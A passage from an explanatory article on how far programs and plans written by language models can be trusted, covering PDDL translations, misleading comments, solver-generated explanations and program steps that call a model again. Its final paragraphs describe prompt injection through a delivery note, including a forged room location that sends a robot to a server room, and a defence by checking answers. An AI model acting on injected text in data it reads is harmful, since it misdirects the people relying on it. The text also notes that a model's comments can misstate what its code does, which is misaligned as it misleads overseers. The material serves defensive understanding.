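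With the statistics, aggressive methods, which guess, needed around 40% fewer model calls than conservative ones on Coin Collector, but more of their actions failed. A failed move does no harm in a text game, but Huang and colleagues recommend conservative methods for work such as running a laboratory protocol, where a failed action may be irreversible. They haven't tested that advice outside their two simulations.

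### Why the model wrote this program

Suppose again that the prompt mentions the manager's preference for the spare key in the kitchen. A language model translates the errand into a PDDL file that includes the spare key but leaves out the one in the hall, so the planner sends the robot to the kitchen. The plan controls every step and works in the building, but neither the file nor the plan mentions the manager.

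An investigator can find the influence of the sentence about the manager by having the model translate the errand again without it, several times if the output varies, and comparing the files. This is easier than comparing two chains of thought, because anything in the prompt that affects the robot's route can do so only by changing the file. The change can be as subtle as the order in which the keys are listed. If the file lists both keys and they are equally far away, the planner may take whichever comes first, and the manager's preference may have led the model to list the spare first.

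The comparison also doesn't show how the preference changed the file. To find that out, the investigator still has to use the model's rationale and activations, despite the difficulties with both.

### What the comments claim

Programs often contain explanations of their own. A model might write:

```
# use the nearest key
key = "spare_key"
```

The guarantee covers the instructions but not the comments or variable names. Python ignores everything after the `#`, so the comment can be false without affecting the result. A variable name can be false too. If the model had written `nearest_key = "spare_key"`, the program would run just as well.

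The comment may still have influenced the program, because the model wrote it before the line that chooses the key. If a researcher changed the comment to "use the key in the hall" and let the model continue from there, the next line might well be different. A comment is in effect a short chain of thought inside the program. Deleting it after the program is finished does not change what the program does.

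Some systems generate the explanation from the formulas instead of having the model write it freely. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes one such method, which it uses because its solver returns answers without readable reasoning. The method applies rules to known facts until it reaches the answer, or works backward from the question, so each step in the explanation uses a rule from the formal problem.

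That makes the explanation a sound argument for the answer. But like a STRIPS triangle table, it doesn't show how the search went, and the solver may have found the answer by a different route. If the formal problem omits the lock on the storeroom, the explanation will omit it too.

### Steps that call a language model again

A program written by a model can itself call a language model. Suppose the parcel robot has to find the right room from a delivery note:

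```
note = read("delivery_note")
room = ask_model("Which room is the parcel in?", note)
fetch("parcel", room)
```

The program fixes the order of the steps and how the answer is used, but not the answer itself. If the model replies "kitchen", the robot goes to the kitchen, and the program contains no reason for that choice. The second line can therefore go wrong in any way that a language model's answer can.

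The same is true of a language model at either end of a solver. By deleting rules, the model in SymbolLKG determines which problem the solver receives. Logic-LM sometimes uses a language model to interpret the solver's result, for instance to conclude from a list with a convertible in position 1 that the convertible is the oldest. LLM+P ends by translating the plan into English, so an operator who wants to know what the robot will do should read the planner's list of actions rather than the translation.

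An attacker can exploit a step like `ask_model`. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes prompt injections that give an agent a different task from those that leave the task alone and corrupt its data. If someone writes "Unlock the front door" on the delivery note, a program in a design like CaMeL's has no step for the front door, and the model that reads the note can't add one. But if the note falsely says that the parcel is in the server room, the program will store that location in `room` and send the robot there.

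A developer can limit the damage by having the program check the answer before using it. For example, the program could accept only rooms where deliveries normally go. The robot would then never enter the server room on this errand, although a forged note could still send it to the wrong permitted room.
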